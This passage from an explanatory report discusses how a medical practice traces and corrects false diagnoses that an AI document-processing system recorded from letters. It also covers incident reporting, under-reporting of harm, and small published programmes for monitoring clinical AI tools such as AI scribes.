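Searching for diabetes may also be too narrow, because the new instructions may have led the system to record relatives' heart disease or breast cancer as the patient's too. It would be better to search for the cause by listing every diagnosis that step 2 extracted under the new instructions from a sentence that mentions a relative. The practice could also run all 2,400 letters through the repaired system and compare the results. This would also reveal missing drugs, which leave no wrong code to search for.

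For each of the 120 patients, the manager then has to follow the code forward:

| Where the false diagnosis went | What the practice has to do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | Mark the diagnosis as entered in error | Which entry came from the misreading |
| Eye screening service | Cancel the recall | Which booking relied on that entry |
| Insurer | Withdraw the claim and correct the diagnosis on file | Which claim included the code |
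| Hospitals | Send a correction to each recipient | Which referral letters copied the diagnosis |
| Patient | Explain the error and ask what followed from it | Who received a message, and what it contained |

A log that records only the six steps in order would not connect a particular code with a later referral letter, so the practice would have to search every document it had sent about these patients. Forward traceability gives the manager a list of recipients instead.

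Marking the false diagnosis as an error is better than deleting it, because a doctor who sees a copy elsewhere can find out that the practice has withdrawn it. FHIR, the health data standard, has a status for this purpose. But a hospital's system may keep its own copy, and if it later sends the patient's list of diagnoses back to the practice, the false one could return.

UK and EU data protection law requires organisations that correct personal data to tell everyone they sent it to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An organisation with poor records of where it sent the data can more easily argue that the effort would be disproportionate.

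Patients need an explanation even if they suffered no obvious harm. Some may have told a travel insurer about the diagnosis or changed their diet, and no log at the practice would show this. Others may have acted on the message in ways that need medical attention.

### Incident reporting in 2026

Correcting the 120 records helps one practice. Other practices may use the same product with the same instructions, and they will learn of the fault only if the first practice or the vendor reports it.

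Most health care reporting systems predate these products. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and hospitals must report device-related deaths and serious injuries. US law generally doesn't treat software for purely administrative work as a medical device, so an error in a billing or scheduling agent may fall outside these rules. In the UK, staff and patients can report problems with medical devices, including software, through the Yellow Card scheme, and NHS staff can record other safety incidents in a separate national system. The EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but most of its high-risk rules don't apply yet.

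The reports that do exist are hard to interpret. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analysed 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning, reported to the FDA between 2015 and 2021. Most concerned problems with the device or its data. Problems with how people used the device were much rarer but more likely to involve harm. The number of reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, because it depends on who recognises a problem and takes the time to report it.

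Older research suggests that reporting systems miss most harm. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94% for drug side effects. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI workflows.

Under-reporting could be worse for AI errors, because the person who finds the error may not know that software caused it. A nurse who sees a false diagnosis can delete it and carry on with the appointment without reporting it. Even if she files a report, she may write that a colleague entered the wrong code. In the London case, the NHS described the error as human, so anyone counting AI incidents from such descriptions would leave it out. Audit logs that identify the software would help, and so would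 a question about AI on the reporting form.

Near misses are worth reporting too. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* recommends that organisations review incidents and near misses in the handover between AI and health care staff. Every false diagnosis that the clerk corrects before step 4 is a near miss. If she records the type of error with each correction, the practice may notice a recurring fault before a patient rings.

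### Who pays for monitoring, and what programmes publish

The Utah agreement makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring its own system. If physicians reviewed 10% of 20,000 renewals a year at five minutes each, they would need about 167 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a company, but the sample would have the limits described above. Independent reviews, phone calls to patients and access to full records would cost more, and the company has little commercial reason to add them unless the state requires it.

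At the practice, checking 6 of the day's 120 letters would take the clerk about 18 minutes. The work of tracing a fault is less predictable and may fall to other organisations, such as a hospital that has to correct its copies.

Holland & Knight reports that in July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, proposed a separate payment category for software that provides clinical services. Twenty-one billing codes would move to a new payment track in 2027. The firm warns that paying per use could increase use and spending without a clear link to outcomes. A payer could instead make part of the payment conditional on audits, because otherwise every extra check reduces the seller's profit.

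AI systems can make retrospective checks faster. *RadCoT* describes a method that looks for errors in finished radiology reports and adds about seven seconds per report with GPT-4o. The method missed roughly a quarter of complex errors of interpretation, and its developers expect a larger share of false alarms in ordinary practice, where errors are rarer than in their test set. They recommend it as a first pass before human review.

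Published monitoring programmes are mostly small. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. They looked for omissions, invented content, bias and material that didn't belong, and rated how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it. If reviewers found no errors of a particular dangerous type in a sample of that size, about 60 of the 7,545 notes could still contain one, assuming the sample was random and the reviewers missed nothing.

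*Beyond Time Saved* proposes checking a similar share of notes, 1 in 20, but asks the clinician to write or dictate a short version before looking at the AI's draft. This takes longer, but it can reveal omissions that a clinician who starts from the draft might overlook. The framework also recommends extra checks on first consultations, serious diagnoses and conversations that involve relatives.

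El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews of clinical AI and found broad support for monitoring after release, but little agreement on methods, the thresholds that should trigger action, or what that action should be. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, the strongest evidence on live monitoring comes from a few studies, mostly in high-income settings and weighted towards radiology. El Arab and colleagues also excluded purely administrative systems unless they had direct clinical relevance, so evidence on monitoring claims, bookings and other office work may be even more limited.
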